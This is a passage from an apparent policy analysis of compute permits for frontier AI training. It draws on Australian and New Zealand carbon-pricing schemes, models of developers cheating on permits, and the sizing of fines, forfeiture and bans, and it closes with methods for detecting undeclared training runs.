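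### Australia, 2012 to 2014

Australia sold carbon units at a fixed price for two years. Under the *Clean Energy Act 2011*, liable companies had to surrender one unit for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emitted. They could buy units from the regulator for A$23 each in the year from July 2012 and A$24.15 the following year. The Act did not cap total sales in those years, although it set a maximum for each application. The scheme directly covered 50 per cent of national emissions, according to *Australia Pricing Mechanism* (2011), a summary by the American climate think tank C2ES.

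The Act prevented hoarding by cancelling each purchased unit as soon as the regulator issued it. Buyers could not transfer these units. Some companies also received free units, which they could sell to each other or return to the government for cash. Free units expired if they were still unused the following February. A company that surrendered too many units got a refund, so buying a few extra carried little risk.

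The price did not depend on how many permits were sold. Hawker Britton's *Carbon Price Update* (2013), a lobbying firm's briefing, explains that the price was to rise by 2.5 per cent a year after inflation for three years, before capped trading began in July 2015. The Act listed the prices in dollars, including A$25.40 for the third year. Companies could plan years ahead, but the regulator could not have raised the price if emissions had surged.

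In the first year, 350 companies and local councils surrendered units worth A$6.531bn, according to the regulator's figures as reported by Australian Manufacturing. At A$23 each, that is about 284 million units. More than 104 million of them were free, so emitters paid for about 180 million, and net revenue was A$4.14bn. Five electricity companies accounted for A$2.03bn of that, so revenue depended heavily on a few buyers, as it would with frontier AI.

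Revenue was about A$1.2bn below the forecast. Because the price was fixed, the error must have been in the number of units sold. If the government had correctly predicted how many units it would give away, it sold about 52 million fewer than expected, a shortfall of more than a fifth. A fixed price produces this kind of error. The shortfall was welcome to a government worried about emissions, but sales could equally have exceeded the forecast.

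Emissions from Australia's 350 largest corporate emitters fell about 6 per cent, from 342 million tonnes in 2011–12 to 321 million in 2012–13, according to an investor group's analysis of the regulator's data reported by ThinkToSustain. RenewEconomy's *Electricity sector drives down Australia emissions in last 12 months* reports that national emissions fell by 1.1 per cent in the year to March 2014, mostly because of electricity generation. For 2013–14, Climate Control News' *National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting data released* gives 312 million tonnes of direct emissions from 420 corporations, but this is a different group, so the figure can't be compared with the earlier corporate totals.

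The carbon price may well have caused part of the fall, because the fall was concentrated in an industry that had to pay it. But the same government plan subsidised renewable energy and energy efficiency, so comparing emissions before and after can't separate the effect of the price from that of the subsidies. Changes in electricity demand could also have contributed. Similar power stations that did not have to pay would provide better evidence, but there were few of them because the scheme covered the whole industry.

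Evidence on compliance is also limited. According to Mondaq's *Emissions Reporting*, a company that surrendered too few units had to pay 130 per cent of the carbon price for each missing unit. In the first year that was A$29.90, or A$6.90 more than buying the unit. The scheme applied to around 350 companies, and about 350 entities surrendered units. This suggests that most companies took part, but it does not show whether each one surrendered enough.

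The scheme ended for political reasons. A new government promised to abolish what it called the carbon tax, and the Australian Government's memorandum to the repeal bills cites the pressure on business and the cost of regulation. The repeal took effect on 1 July 2014 (Clean Energy Regulator, *Corporate emissions and energy data 2013–14*), so nobody paid A$25.40 and capped trading never began. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement to F2014L00176* (2014) had already dropped the planned auction rules, on the grounds that units would have no value after the scheme ended.

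The repeal suggests that selling units at a fixed price has a political weakness, though it doesn't show that the approach failed. Companies that hold valuable permits have a reason to defend the law that created them, but most Australian emitters held nothing that repeal would make worthless. Expecting repeal can also weaken a scheme before it ends, because a company that thinks the price will disappear next year has little reason to invest in cleaner equipment. Similarly, an AI developer that expected repeal could delay a training run for a few months and avoid paying for the permit.

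### New Zealand, 2009 to 2021

New Zealand added a fixed-price option to an existing market. Companies in its emissions trading scheme could use units they had received free, bought from other companies or earned by planting forests. From 2009, they could also pay the government NZ$25 per tonne. The government sold these units without limit, and as in Australia, each one counted at once towards the buyer's obligation and could not be resold. The government introduced the option as temporary protection against high costs but kept the price at NZ$25 for over a decade. *Extending access to the fixed-price option* (Ministry for the Environment, 2020) gives the official account.

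In 2019, companies used the fixed-price option for about half their emissions, or 20.2 million tonnes, which comes to about NZ$505m at NZ$25 a tonne. The option usually kept market prices from going much above NZ$25. However, the Ministry notes that buyers who expected higher prices might pay more than NZ$25 for other units, because those could be saved for later years. The official price therefore limits resale prices only when a permit from the regulator gives the same rights as a permit from another company.

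Because companies could save units, the fixed-price option could also undermine a future cap. Suppose a company owes 100 units and has received 100 free. If it expects the price to rise, it can pay the government NZ$2,500 to cover this year's emissions and keep the free units. In a later year, it can use them to emit 100 tonnes more than the cap would otherwise allow. By June 2019, companies had saved an estimated 132 million units, about four times the number they surrendered that year.

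The government decided to end the option because it wanted a firm limit on the supply of units. In a 2019 announcement, published by Scoop as *Latest ETS reforms target transparency and compliance*, the minister promised to remove the option by the end of 2022 and to increase compliance. The second promise implies that some companies had not been meeting their obligations, though the announcement doesn't give a number.

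The original bill would have ended the option on the day of the first auction, which the government expected in early 2021. Companies would still have owed units for their 2020 emissions, and one auction could not have supplied them all. They would have had to buy the rest from holders of saved units. Those holders had plenty, but because companies had no other source, they could have charged almost as much as the penalty for not handing over units.

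The Ministry therefore proposed keeping the fixed-price option for 2020 emissions but changing its price to NZ$35. This was the midpoint between two planned auction settings, a minimum price of NZ$20 and a price of NZ$50 at which the government would release extra units. The Ministry did not base it on the harm a tonne of emissions does or on a sales target. Of the 133 responses to its consultation, 26 wanted a higher price and 23 broadly supported the proposal. Eight opposed it because they objected to higher carbon prices in general, and seven thought it unfair to change the price for a year that had already begun. The Ministry estimated that updating the registry would cost only NZ$102,000, so a government can change a fixed price cheaply once it has political agreement.

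It also expected hardly anyone to pay NZ$35, since units were trading below NZ$25 in May 2020. Auctions began in 2021, with 19 million units on sale that year (Scoop, *Emissions Pricing Reaches Significant Milestone*), and by December the price had reached NZ$68 (Gray, 2021, *NZ carbon prices hit record $68/unit at auction, post COP26*). The NZ$35 price was reasonable when officials chose it, but it quickly fell behind the market. The earlier price of NZ$25 may not have been far too low, because the new cap later made units scarcer and companies came to expect stricter climate policy.

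The option's effect on emissions is harder to judge. The 20.2 million tonnes measure how much companies used the option, not how much less they would have emitted at a higher price. The Ministry describes its own analysis as mainly qualitative.

Companies still held saved units after the fixed-price option ended. The New Zealand Government's *2025 update to New Zealand Emissions Trading Scheme limits* (2025) still treats this surplus as a risk to the country's targets, because companies can use it instead of cutting emissions. Free allocation and forestry contributed to the surplus along with the fixed price. For compute, the risk would be greater if developers could save the fixed-price permits themselves. If a regulator later switched to a cap of three runs a year, companies might already hold ten unused permits.

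## Working out who is tempted to cheat

So far, each of the six developers has either bought a permit or stayed out, but it could also train without a permit and hope that the regulator doesn't notice. Some formal models of AI rules leave this option out. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for the maker of a general-purpose model and for the companies that adapt it. They assume strict penalties, so every company either meets its minimum or gives up the product. They find that a weak minimum for the adapters alone can make the final product less safe, because the maker then leaves the safety work to them. A permit regulator can't assume compliance, since a developer that trains secretly may save hundreds of millions of dollars.

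Whether a developer cheats depends on four numbers: its permit value v, the price p, the probability q that the regulator detects and punishes an unpermitted run, and the sanction S. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every developer faces the same q and S, cares only about its average gain, and can pay the fine. The values of q and S below are illustrative, and estimating realistic ones is a separate problem.

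### When the only punishment is a fine

A developer that buys a permit gains v − p, and one that stays out gains nothing. A developer that cheats keeps its run even if caught, and pays S with probability q, so it gains v − qS on average.

A developer whose run is worth more than the permit would otherwise buy one. By cheating, it saves p and risks a fine that costs it qS on average. A developer whose run is worth less than the permit would otherwise stay out. By cheating, it gains v and takes the same risk. Both cases fit into one line:

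gain from cheating = (the smaller of v and p) − qS

Suppose the price is $360m and the expected penalty qS is $180m. A, B and C each gain $180m by cheating instead of buying, because each saves the same $360m, even though A's run is worth nearly twice as much as C's. D can't afford a permit and gains $170m, its permit value of $350m minus the expected penalty. E gains $20m, and F would lose $100m.

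Nobody cheats if the expected penalty, qS, is at least the permit price, p. If qS is lower, every developer that could have afforded a permit does better by cheating. Deterring cheating on a $350m permit takes an expected penalty of at least $350m, whether the regulator announced that price or bidders set it.

When demand changes, the sanction needed under an auction changes too, while the sanction needed under a fixed price stays the same. If q is 0.3, the sanction has to be at least p/0.3. For a posted price of $150m that is $500m, even if every run becomes ten times as profitable. An auction of three permits at $350m each needs a sanction of $1,167m. If all six values double, the auction price rises to $700m and the required sanction to $2,333m. A legal maximum fine of $1.2bn would therefore be high enough for the first auction but too low for the second. A regulator that keeps raising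 its posted price to hold down the number of runs has the same problem.

### Six developers and a $600m fine

Let q be 0.3 and S be $600m, so the expected penalty is $180m. At a posted price of $150m, a permit costs less than the expected penalty. A, B, C, D and E buy one, F stays out, and nobody cheats.

At a posted price of $360m, nobody buys a permit. A, B and C could afford one but save money by cheating, and D and E cheat because their runs are worth more than $180m. The regulator ends up with five unpermitted runs instead of the three permitted runs it wanted.

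In an auction of three permits, the possibility of cheating lowers the bids. A would gain $720m by cheating, so a permit is worth having only if it costs less than $180m, and A bids that amount. B, C, D and E bid $180m for the same reason. F, which would not cheat, bids its full $80m. With five equal bids for three permits, the regulator has to draw lots. The highest losing bid sets the price at $180m, and the two that lose the draw train without permits.

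The auction therefore produces five runs, the same number as a posted price of $180m (if developers buy when the two options cost the same). The government's average income is also the same, at $900m. The auction raises $540m from permits and an average of $360m from fines. A posted price of $180m raises all $900m from permits, while at $360m the government sells no permits and collects an average of $900m in fines. In all three cases the law works like a tax of $180m on each run, although each cheat pays either $600m or nothing.

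The table shows what happens as the expected penalty rises.

| Expected penalty | Auction of three permits | Posted price of $360m | Posted price of $150m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | 3 buy, 3 cheat | 6 cheat | 6 cheat |
| $180m | 3 buy, 2 cheat | 5 cheat | 5 buy |
| $240m | 3 buy, 1 cheats | 4 cheat | 5 buy |
| $360m | 3 buy | 3 buy | 5 buy |

The auction and the posted price of $360m lead to the same number of runs in every row. If the expected penalty is too low to stop the fourth developer, the number of companies that train depends on the penalty, and the cap determines only how many of them hold a permit. To limit the number of runs to three by either method, the regulator needs an expected penalty of at least $350m, because D's run is worth that much.

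A regulator with an expected penalty of $180m therefore can't hold the number of runs at three, but it can still influence whether companies train openly or secretly. If it lowers its price from $360m to $150m, the same five companies train, but all five now apply for permits, so the regulator knows about their runs in advance and can refuse a company with poor security. A reserve price in the auction can have the opposite effect. With a reserve of $300m, no developer bids enough to get a permit, and all five companies train secretly.

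### When a caught developer also loses the run

The law could include forfeiture, for example by making a caught developer delete its model. A developer that cheats would then keep the value of its run only if it escaped detection, so its average gain would be (1 − q)v − qS. The next table compares its options at a price of $360m.

| Developer | Permit value | Gain from buying | Gain from cheating, fine only | Gain from cheating, fine and forfeiture |
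|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900m | $540m | $720m | $450m |
| B | $700m | $340m | $520m | $310m |
| C | $500m | $140m | $320m | $170m |
| D | $350m | −$10m | $170m | $65m |
| E | $200m | −$160m | $20m | −$40m |
| F | $80m | −$280m | −$100m | −$124m |

With forfeiture, A and B buy a permit because they have too much to lose, while C and D cheat. E and F stay out because their runs are worth too little to justify the risk.

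In general, a developer cheats only if that is better than both honest options. It is better than staying out if (1 − q)v is greater than qS, which means

v > qS/(1 − q)

It is better than buying if (1 − q)v − qS is greater than v − p, which means

v < p/q − S

With the numbers above, the first limit is $257m and the second is $600m. Only developers between these limits are tempted to cheat. The price always falls within this band when the band exists. Temptation is greatest for a developer whose run is worth exactly the price, because it gains nothing by buying a permit and has less to lose than a richer company.

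If that developer obeys, so do all the others. Full compliance therefore requires qS to be at least (1 − q)p, or

S ≥ p/q − p

Forfeiture thus reduces the necessary fine by exactly the price of a permit. With q at 0.3, the fines are as follows.

| Permit price | Sanction needed, fine only | Sanction needed with forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| $150m, posted | $500m | $350m |
| $350m, auction of three | $1,167m | $817m |
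| $360m, posted | $1,200m | $840m |
| $700m, auction after values double | $2,333m | $1,633m |

With the $600m fine and forfeiture, everyone complies at any posted price up to $257m. With the fine alone, that limit is $180m. At a price of $150m, A to E buy and nobody cheats.

In the auction, each developer again bids the amount at which winning is no better than cheating. For a developer that would cheat if it lost, that amount is q(v + S), its expected loss from cheating. A bids $450m, B $390m, C $330m and D $285m. E and F would not cheat, so they bid their full values of $200m and $80m. A, B and C win and pay D's bid of $285m, instead of the $350m they would have paid if D had been honest. D then trains without a permit. The auction leads to four runs, as the posted price of $360m does, but with one cheat instead of two. It also selects the three highest-value developers again, which it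 could not do when five companies made the same bid.

If all six values double, the auction price rises to $390m, and both D and E cheat. At the posted price of $360m, only E cheats, because D's run is now worth $700m and D would rather pay than risk losing it. At a posted price of $150m, all six developers buy. A rise in demand can therefore lead some developers to buy a permit instead of cheating when anyone may buy one, but under a cap it raises the profit that losing bidders give up if they obey.

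Forfeiture also makes better detection a stronger deterrent than a larger fine. If the regulator doubles the detection probability q to 0.6 and halves the fine S to $300m, the expected penalty is still $180m. But a developer that cheats now loses its run 60 per cent of the time, so it will risk cheating only if the run is worth more than $450m. A developer with such a valuable run would rather pay $360m for a permit, so nobody cheats at that price.

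Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive an equivalent condition for people who might fake an application. In one example, a loan applicant can earn a genuine credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses the loan, worth 1, and pays a penalty of 1. If the lender detects 5 per cent of fakes, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes the statement. If the lender detects 40 per cent, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Buying a permit corresponds to earning the credential, so a cheaper permit deters cheating just as a cheaper credential would.

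These figures probably understate the effect of forfeiture, because they assume a caught developer recovers what it spent on the run. A expects $2.4bn in revenue from a run that costs $1.5bn. If the regulator takes its model after A has spent the full amount, A loses the $1.5bn and pays the $600m fine. A therefore has a 70 per cent chance of gaining $900m and a 30 per cent chance of losing $2.1bn, so on average it gains nothing by cheating. The loss is smaller if the regulator catches the developer early in the run.

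### A cheap permit that not everyone can buy

A low price prevents cheating only if every developer can buy at that price. Suppose the regulator sells three permits at $150m each, but chooses the buyers by lottery and bans resale. Developers A to E enter, and each has a 40 per cent chance of losing.

If A loses, the low price doesn't help it, because it can't buy a permit at that price. It must either stay out or cheat, and with a $600m fine and forfeiture it gains $450m by cheating. B would gain $310m, C $170m and D $65m. Only E would obey. On average 1.6 of the losers cheat, making 4.6 runs in total. Without forfeiture, E would cheat too, and there would always be five runs.

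To deter A after it lost, the regulator would need a sanction of $2,100m with forfeiture or $3,000m without. If the regulator sold permits to everyone at the same price of $150m, it would need only $350m or $500m. The difference comes entirely from limiting the number of permits.

Resale would remove most of the problem. If E won a permit, it could sell the permit to A for about $300m, which is more than E's own run is worth and less than A would pay to avoid the risk of cheating. After trading, A, B and C would hold the permits and only D would cheat, with a temptation of $65m. An auction produces this result without resale. The problem would also arise if officials chose three developers on merit, because the rejected companies might include the one with the most to gain from training, and it would have no legal way to train at any price.

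### Permits that developers buy by the unit

The theory of cheating in permit markets mostly concerns pollution permits, which firms can buy in any quantity. A developer that needs a permit for each unit of compute can likewise buy permits for some of its compute and cheat on the rest.

According to *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant* (Malik 1990), a firm cheats if the expected fine for its first missing permit is lower than the price of a permit. It leaves further permits unbought until the expected fine for one more missing permit equals that price.

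Suppose a permit for 10^26 FLOP costs $100m and the regulator audits a developer with probability 0.3. The fine starts at a rate of $200m per missing permit, and the rate rises by $100m with each further missing permit. The expected fine therefore starts at $60m per permit, which is less than the price, so the developer cheats. It stops at 1.33 missing permits, where the rate reaches $333m and the expected fine reaches $100m. At a price of $60m or less, it would buy every permit it needed. At $150m, it would be three permits short, so a 50 per cent increase in price more than doubles the violation.

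At a permit price of $100m, a developer uses the same amount of compute whether or not it cheats, because it can still buy or sell permits at that price and so trains until one more unit is worth exactly $100m. A cheating developer that needs 10 units at this price uses all 10 but holds permits for only 8.67. Cheating therefore reduces demand for permits, which lowers the price in a capped market and leads every developer to use more compute. Malik proves that cheating lowers the price if the chance of an audit is constant or depends only on the size of the violation. This matches the six-developer auction, where the price fell from $350m to $180m with a fine alone and to $285m with forfeiture.

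He can't rule out the opposite result if the chance of an audit depends on other things. For example, if inspectors pay less attention to companies that hold many permits, a developer might buy extra ones to avoid suspicion, and the price could rise. A regulator of frontier AI might easily make this mistake, because a company with a long record of buying permits looks respectable.

Malik also notes that the same model describes a firm that evades a pollution tax. The main difference is that the government sets the tax rate, while the market sets the permit price. A fixed-price sale is like the tax because the regulator sets the price, so cheating reduces the number of permits sold at $100m but doesn't make them cheaper for honest developers.

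In *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, Stranlund and Dhanda conclude that two firms facing the same audits and fines cheat by the same amount, even if one has much dirtier equipment. This is because each missing permit saves a firm the market price, which is the same for everyone. The developer above leaves 1.33 units uncovered whether it uses 5 units or 50.

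They conclude that a regulator with a limited budget shouldn't concentrate its audits on firms that find it expensive to cut pollution. If audits cost the same everywhere and all firms face the same fines, it should audit them all at the same rate. When the government instead sets each firm a limit it can't trade, firms with higher costs have more reason to cheat, and the regulator should watch them more closely.

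The six-developer example partly supports this. With a fine alone, A, B and C are equally tempted at any price they can all afford. With forfeiture, their temptation differs because the punishment depends on how much each run is worth. Stranlund and Dhanda's result requires a fine that depends only on the violation, so it doesn't apply to a law with forfeiture. A regulator with such a law has good reason to focus on developers whose runs are worth about as much as a permit.

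### How one developer's cheating affects the others

In a small market, one company's cheating can change the price for everyone. Malik warns that this can make it hard for the market to settle, and this one has only six developers. Suppose that in the auction with forfeiture, D comes to believe that its chance of being caught is 10 per cent, while the others still believe it is 30 per cent. D's bid falls from $285m to $95m. E's bid of $200m now sets the price, so A, B and C each pay $85m less.

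Malik imagines the reverse case, in which a firm pays a fine, decides that audits are more likely than it thought, and wants more permits. A regulator that sells permits at a fixed price can sell the firm more that day, but one that sells them only in occasional auctions has to hold a special sale or make the firm wait.

Closer audits of one developer can also move the cheating to another. Suppose the regulator knows that D cheated last year and raises D's chance of detection from 30 to 50 per cent. D now prefers an honest run and bids its full $350m. This beats C's bid of $330m, so A, B and D win and pay $330m each. C loses its permit and gains $170m by cheating. There are still four runs and one cheat, but the cheat is now a larger developer. To end the cheating, the regulator would have to audit both C and D more closely.

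At a posted price of $360m, closer audits of D would only have stopped D's run. D couldn't have afforded a permit, and the regulator wouldn't have taken one from anyone else to give to D. C would have kept cheating.

Cheating can also weaken a company that buys permits to block a rival. *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating* (Malik, 2001) shows that a dominant firm may hold more permits than it needs, and that some cheating can benefit society by reducing the harm from that firm's market power. In the earlier example, where a monopolist buys the only permit on sale, the rival's run was worth $4bn. If the rival trained without a permit and faced a 30 per cent chance of detection, forfeiture and a $600m fine, it would gain $2.62bn on average. The monopolist would still outbid the rival for the permit, but would keep its monopoly only if the regulator caught the rival.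 Customers would benefit from the competition, but a government that introduced permits because it feared dangerous models would object to an unpermitted one.

### Does weak enforcement favour a cap?

A cap that developers ignore is less strict than it looks, and this changes Weitzman's comparison of caps and prices. Montero (1999), in *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement*, repeats that comparison for a regulator that can't make everyone obey. A cap and a price work equally well, even with cheating, if the regulator knows the costs and benefits of control. If it is uncertain about them, incomplete enforcement strengthens the case for a cap. For example, when the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves are equally steep, Weitzman's formula gives a tie, but Montero finds that the cap is always better.

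Montero (2004) explains the model in *Markets for Environmental Protection*. The regulator inspects firms at random and fines those that have lied about complying. A firm that is caught has to comply the following year but may then cheat again. If the regulator catches 30 per cent of cheats each year, a firm cheats for an average of 3.33 years, including the year it is caught, and then complies for one. So at any time about 23 per cent of the firms that would like to cheat are complying. This share, γ, equals q/(1 + q), where q is the share of cheats caught each year.

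With b and c again the slopes of marginal harm and marginal benefit, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error, the formula becomes

expected advantage of the fixed price = γσ²[c − (2 − γ)b]/(2c²)

With full enforcement, γ is 1 and the formula is the same as Weitzman's. As enforcement weakens, 2 − γ rises towards 2, so the weight on the harm curve nearly doubles. The table applies the formula to the earlier worked cases, with c = 2 and σ² = 16, and adds a case between them.

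| How fast harm rises | Full enforcement | 30 per cent detection |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | Price better by $20m | Price better by $1m |
| b = 1.5 | Price better by $10m | Cap better by $3m |
| b = 6 | Cap better by $80m | Cap better by $40m |

Weak enforcement changes which method is better only in the middle row. In the other two rows, it mainly makes the choice matter less, and if nobody complied, both methods would be useless.

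Montero explains that cheating "softens" a cap. When permits are worth more than the regulator expected, more firms cheat, so the actual total rises with demand instead of staying fixed. In the six-developer auction with an expected penalty of $240m and no forfeiture, a cap of three leads to four runs at the original values and five after all values double. Cheating gives the cap some of the flexibility of a price, but a regulator that chose a cap because a fifth run might be catastrophic would see that flexibility as a failure.

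Montero's result is consistent with the finding that nobody cheats at a posted price of $150m, because it compares the best cap with the best price when inspections are too expensive to make everyone obey. A government that can accept five runs may be able to set a price so low that nobody cheats. If it wants only three runs, it needs a price above $350m, which is at least as tempting to evade as the auction price.

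One of Montero's assumptions also suits pollution better than AI. A power station that complies next year will emit less that year, but a developer that has already trained a dangerous model doesn't make it safer by buying a permit for the next one.

Enforcement may also be stricter under one method than the other. Rohling (2010), in *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities*, considers international agreements in which governments enforce quantities more strictly than prices. In that case, choosing a method by the slopes of the curves alone can be inefficient. Quantity limits might also be enforced more strictly for compute permits, because companies that hold scarce permits lose money when cheating lowers the resale price, and so have a reason to report it. A company that bought a fixed-price permit from an unlimited supply has no resale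 value to protect, though it may still want to stop a competitor from cheating.

### Laboratory tests

Existing permit markets provide little evidence about which firms cheat. Stranlund and Dhanda note that the early American programmes had perfect or nearly perfect compliance, which leaves almost no violations to compare. So economists have turned to experiments.

Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Direct and market effects of enforcing emissions trading programs*, put people in groups of eight. Each person decided how many units of an imaginary product to make and traded permits to make them. Each further unit was worth one less than the last for half the group and two less for the other half. Anyone could make more units than they had permits for, but faced a known chance of an audit and a fine that rose with the size of the violation. The researchers combined three levels of expected penalty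 with three ways of distributing permits and ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 groups.

Some groups received 28 permits and others 56. Given what the units were worth, the permit price would have been about 13 with 28 permits and about 9 with 56 if everybody had obeyed. In theory, the groups with 28 permits therefore needed an expected penalty about one and a half times as high to prevent cheating, for the same reason that a smaller cap on training runs needs a larger sanction.

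The results mostly matched the theory. Stronger enforcement led people to buy more permits, which raised the price and made cheating more tempting. The direct effect of enforcement was larger, so violations fell, but by less than they would have at a constant price. Likewise, in the six-developer auction without forfeiture, raising the expected penalty from $180m to $240m raises the price by $60m, and one developer still cheats.

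Enforcement also had no direct effect on how much people produced, and reduced production only by raising the permit price. A regulator that sells compute permits at a fixed price can't get this effect, because its price doesn't rise. As long as a developer buys at least some of the permits it needs, more audits will make it buy more of them without reducing its compute. The government gets more revenue and better records, but it has to raise the price to reduce training.

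In theory, the initial distribution of permits should not have mattered, but people who started with many permits and were likely to sell some kept more than predicted and cheated less. Those who had to buy cheated more. Murphy and Stranlund (2007), in *A laboratory investigation of compliance behavior under tradable emissions rights*, found the same pattern in a larger set of experiments, including some with penalties that should have made everyone comply. They considered several explanations, including caution about risk and attachment to what people already own, but none was satisfactory. In an auction or a fixed-price sale, every developer starts without a permit and has to buy one. If the pattern holds for companies, both methods will lead to more cheating than a scheme that gives permits away.

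These experiments may also make people look more honest than they would be in a real scheme. Murphy and Stranlund described the task as ordinary production and did not mention pollution. Cason and Raymond (2010) found that people complied significantly less often when the task was described in environmental terms than when it was described neutrally, though permit prices were the same. Nobody knows whether describing it in terms of AI safety would have a similar effect. The sums at stake in a laboratory are also tiny, and a company's managers may fear prison or disgrace more than a fine.

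The 2007 experiments are most useful for judging the lottery. When people could trade permits, those with more to gain from production did not cheat more, as Stranlund and Dhanda had predicted. In separate sessions, Murphy and Stranlund gave people permits they could not trade. There, those with more to gain committed significantly larger violations and responded much more strongly to better enforcement. A developer like A is in the same position after it loses a lottery without resale. A regulator that rationed cheap permits through such a lottery would have to pay closest attention to the unsuccessful applicants with the most valuable projects.

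## Setting audits and penalties that hold

Nobody gains by cheating if the expected penalty is at least the permit price. To set the sanction, a regulator can estimate the highest price a permit is likely to reach and divide it by the estimated probability that it would detect and punish an unpermitted run. It then checks that it could collect that much from the developers most likely to cheat.

### Estimating the price and the chance of punishment

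The regulator knows the price in a fixed-price sale but has to guess it before an auction, and the result of the last auction can mislead it. In the earlier auction with a $600m fine and no forfeiture, cheating pushed the price down to $180m. A regulator that looked only at that price would divide it by 0.3 and conclude that its $600m fine was exactly high enough. The regulator needs to estimate what the price would be if everyone obeyed, using evidence such as developers' revenue forecasts and spending on chips. It should also plan for a surge in demand, which would raise the price to $700m in the six-developer example.

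The law could set the fine as a multiple of the permit price, so that the two rise together. Australia charged 130 per cent of the carbon price for each missing unit, which would deter cheating only if the chance of punishment was at least 77 per cent. If the chance is 30 per cent, the fine has to be 3.33 times the permit price. Cheating can push down the auction price, and the fine with it, so the law should also set a minimum fine in dollars.

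A violation is less likely to be punished than to be noticed. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that evidence reaches the regulator, a 70 per cent chance that the regulator can then prove the violation, and a 70 per cent chance that the penalty survives an appeal. The probability of punishment is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent. If better monitoring raised the chance of evidence reaching the regulator to 90 per cent, the probability of punishment would rise only to about 44 per cent.

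| Chance of punishment | Sanction for a $350m permit | Sanction for a $700m permit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,500m | $7,000m |
| 20% | $1,750m | $3,500m |
| 30% | $1,167m | $2,333m |
| 60% | $583m | $1,167m |

If the regulator thinks the probability of detection is 30 per cent, its sanction for the $350m permit is $583m too low if the true figure is 20 per cent, but $292m too high if it is 40 per cent. An uncertain regulator should therefore use a figure near the low end of its range. Developers act on the probability they believe, so a regulator with good detection methods also has to convince them that the methods work.

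### Can the regulator collect the fine?

*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15m, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require compute permits, but a permit law might copy this maximum, which a legislature has already accepted. The table shows the highest permit price that such a fine would support if the chance of punishment were 30 per cent.

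| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Highest price, fine only | Highest price, with forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $60m | $18m | $26m |
| $10bn | $300m | $90m | $129m |
| $50bn | $1,500m | $450m | $643m |
| $78bn | $2,340m | $702m | $1,003m |

For a company with $50bn in turnover, the maximum fine is high enough for the original auction but too low after permit values double. For a start-up, it is far too low in either case. Basing the maximum on the previous year's turnover makes the problem worse in a fast-growing industry. If a company's turnover has just risen from $10bn to $50bn, the regulator can fine it at most $300m.

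A court might also reject the full amount. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. A fine of $1.17bn is more than three times the $350m the developer saved by not buying a permit. The regulator would have to explain that the difference makes up for the runs it never discovers. A judge who looks only at the case at hand may find this unfair.

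Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaking the rules as for withholding requested documents, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. That approach would suit a permit law well. If the fine for refusing an audit were much lower than the fine for a hidden training run, a guilty developer would refuse the audit.

Even if the law sets no maximum fine, the regulator can't collect more money than a developer has. If D has assets of $500m, a $1.17bn fine would bankrupt it but cost its owners only $500m. With a 30 per cent chance of punishment, the expected penalty is therefore $150m. To deter D from cheating on a $350m permit, the regulator would have to raise that chance to 70 per cent.

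One solution is a deposit that the developer loses if the regulator catches it breaking the rules. But a developer that plans to train in secret won't apply for a permit, so the regulator would have to require the deposit from anyone who owns or rents enough chips for a covered run. Companies that use their chips only to serve customers would then also have to tie up hundreds of millions of dollars. Making a developer's parent company and main investors liable would cost honest firms less. Prison sentences for managers who knowingly approve an illegal run don't depend on the company's assets, though prosecutors would need stronger proof.

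### Banning developers from later sales

A regulator could also ban a caught developer from buying permits for several years. At a posted price of $360m, A gains $540m from each permitted run, B gains $340m and C gains $140m. If they discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, a five-year ban costs A about $2,047m, B $1,289m and C $531m. With a 30 per cent chance of punishment, the ban adds $614m to A's expected penalty, $387m to B's and $159m to C's.

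Together with a $600m fine, this is enough to make A and B buy permits. C's expected penalty is $339m, slightly below the $360m permit price, so it still cheats. D and E also cheat, because they were never going to buy a permit at that price and so lose nothing from a ban. A ban therefore works on the developers that gain most from the legal market, but the fine alone has to deter those that can't afford a permit.

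A ban also tempts the banned developer to train illegally, because it has no legal way to train at any price, like A after it lost the lottery. The regulator therefore has to watch it more closely. In an auction, its competitors gain from its absence. Without A, the three permits go to B, C and D at E's bid of $200m each, and revenue falls from $1,050m to $600m. This gives competitors a good reason to report real violations, but also to make false accusations.

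### Finding undeclared training

Researchers have studied detection mostly for agreements between countries. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides trust to check the results without revealing secrets. A national regulator has an easier task because it can search buildings and order companies to hand over records, whereas under an international agreement a foreign government might help a developer hide.

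In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the search for undeclared training into two parts. Inspectors have to account for all the computation in the data centres they know about and find any undeclared data centres.

Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, which at the speed assumed earlier can perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take half of this capacity, so even rough records would reveal it. In a data centre with 500,000 chips, the same run would take only 5 per cent of capacity, so inspectors would need records accurate to within 5 per cent to detect it. As data centres grow, a regulator therefore needs more precise accounting to find a run of the same size.

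A power meter could provide a check that doesn't rely on the company's records. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested such a check in simulations. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the check detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective concealment tested, it missed up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day it still detected at least 87 per cent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

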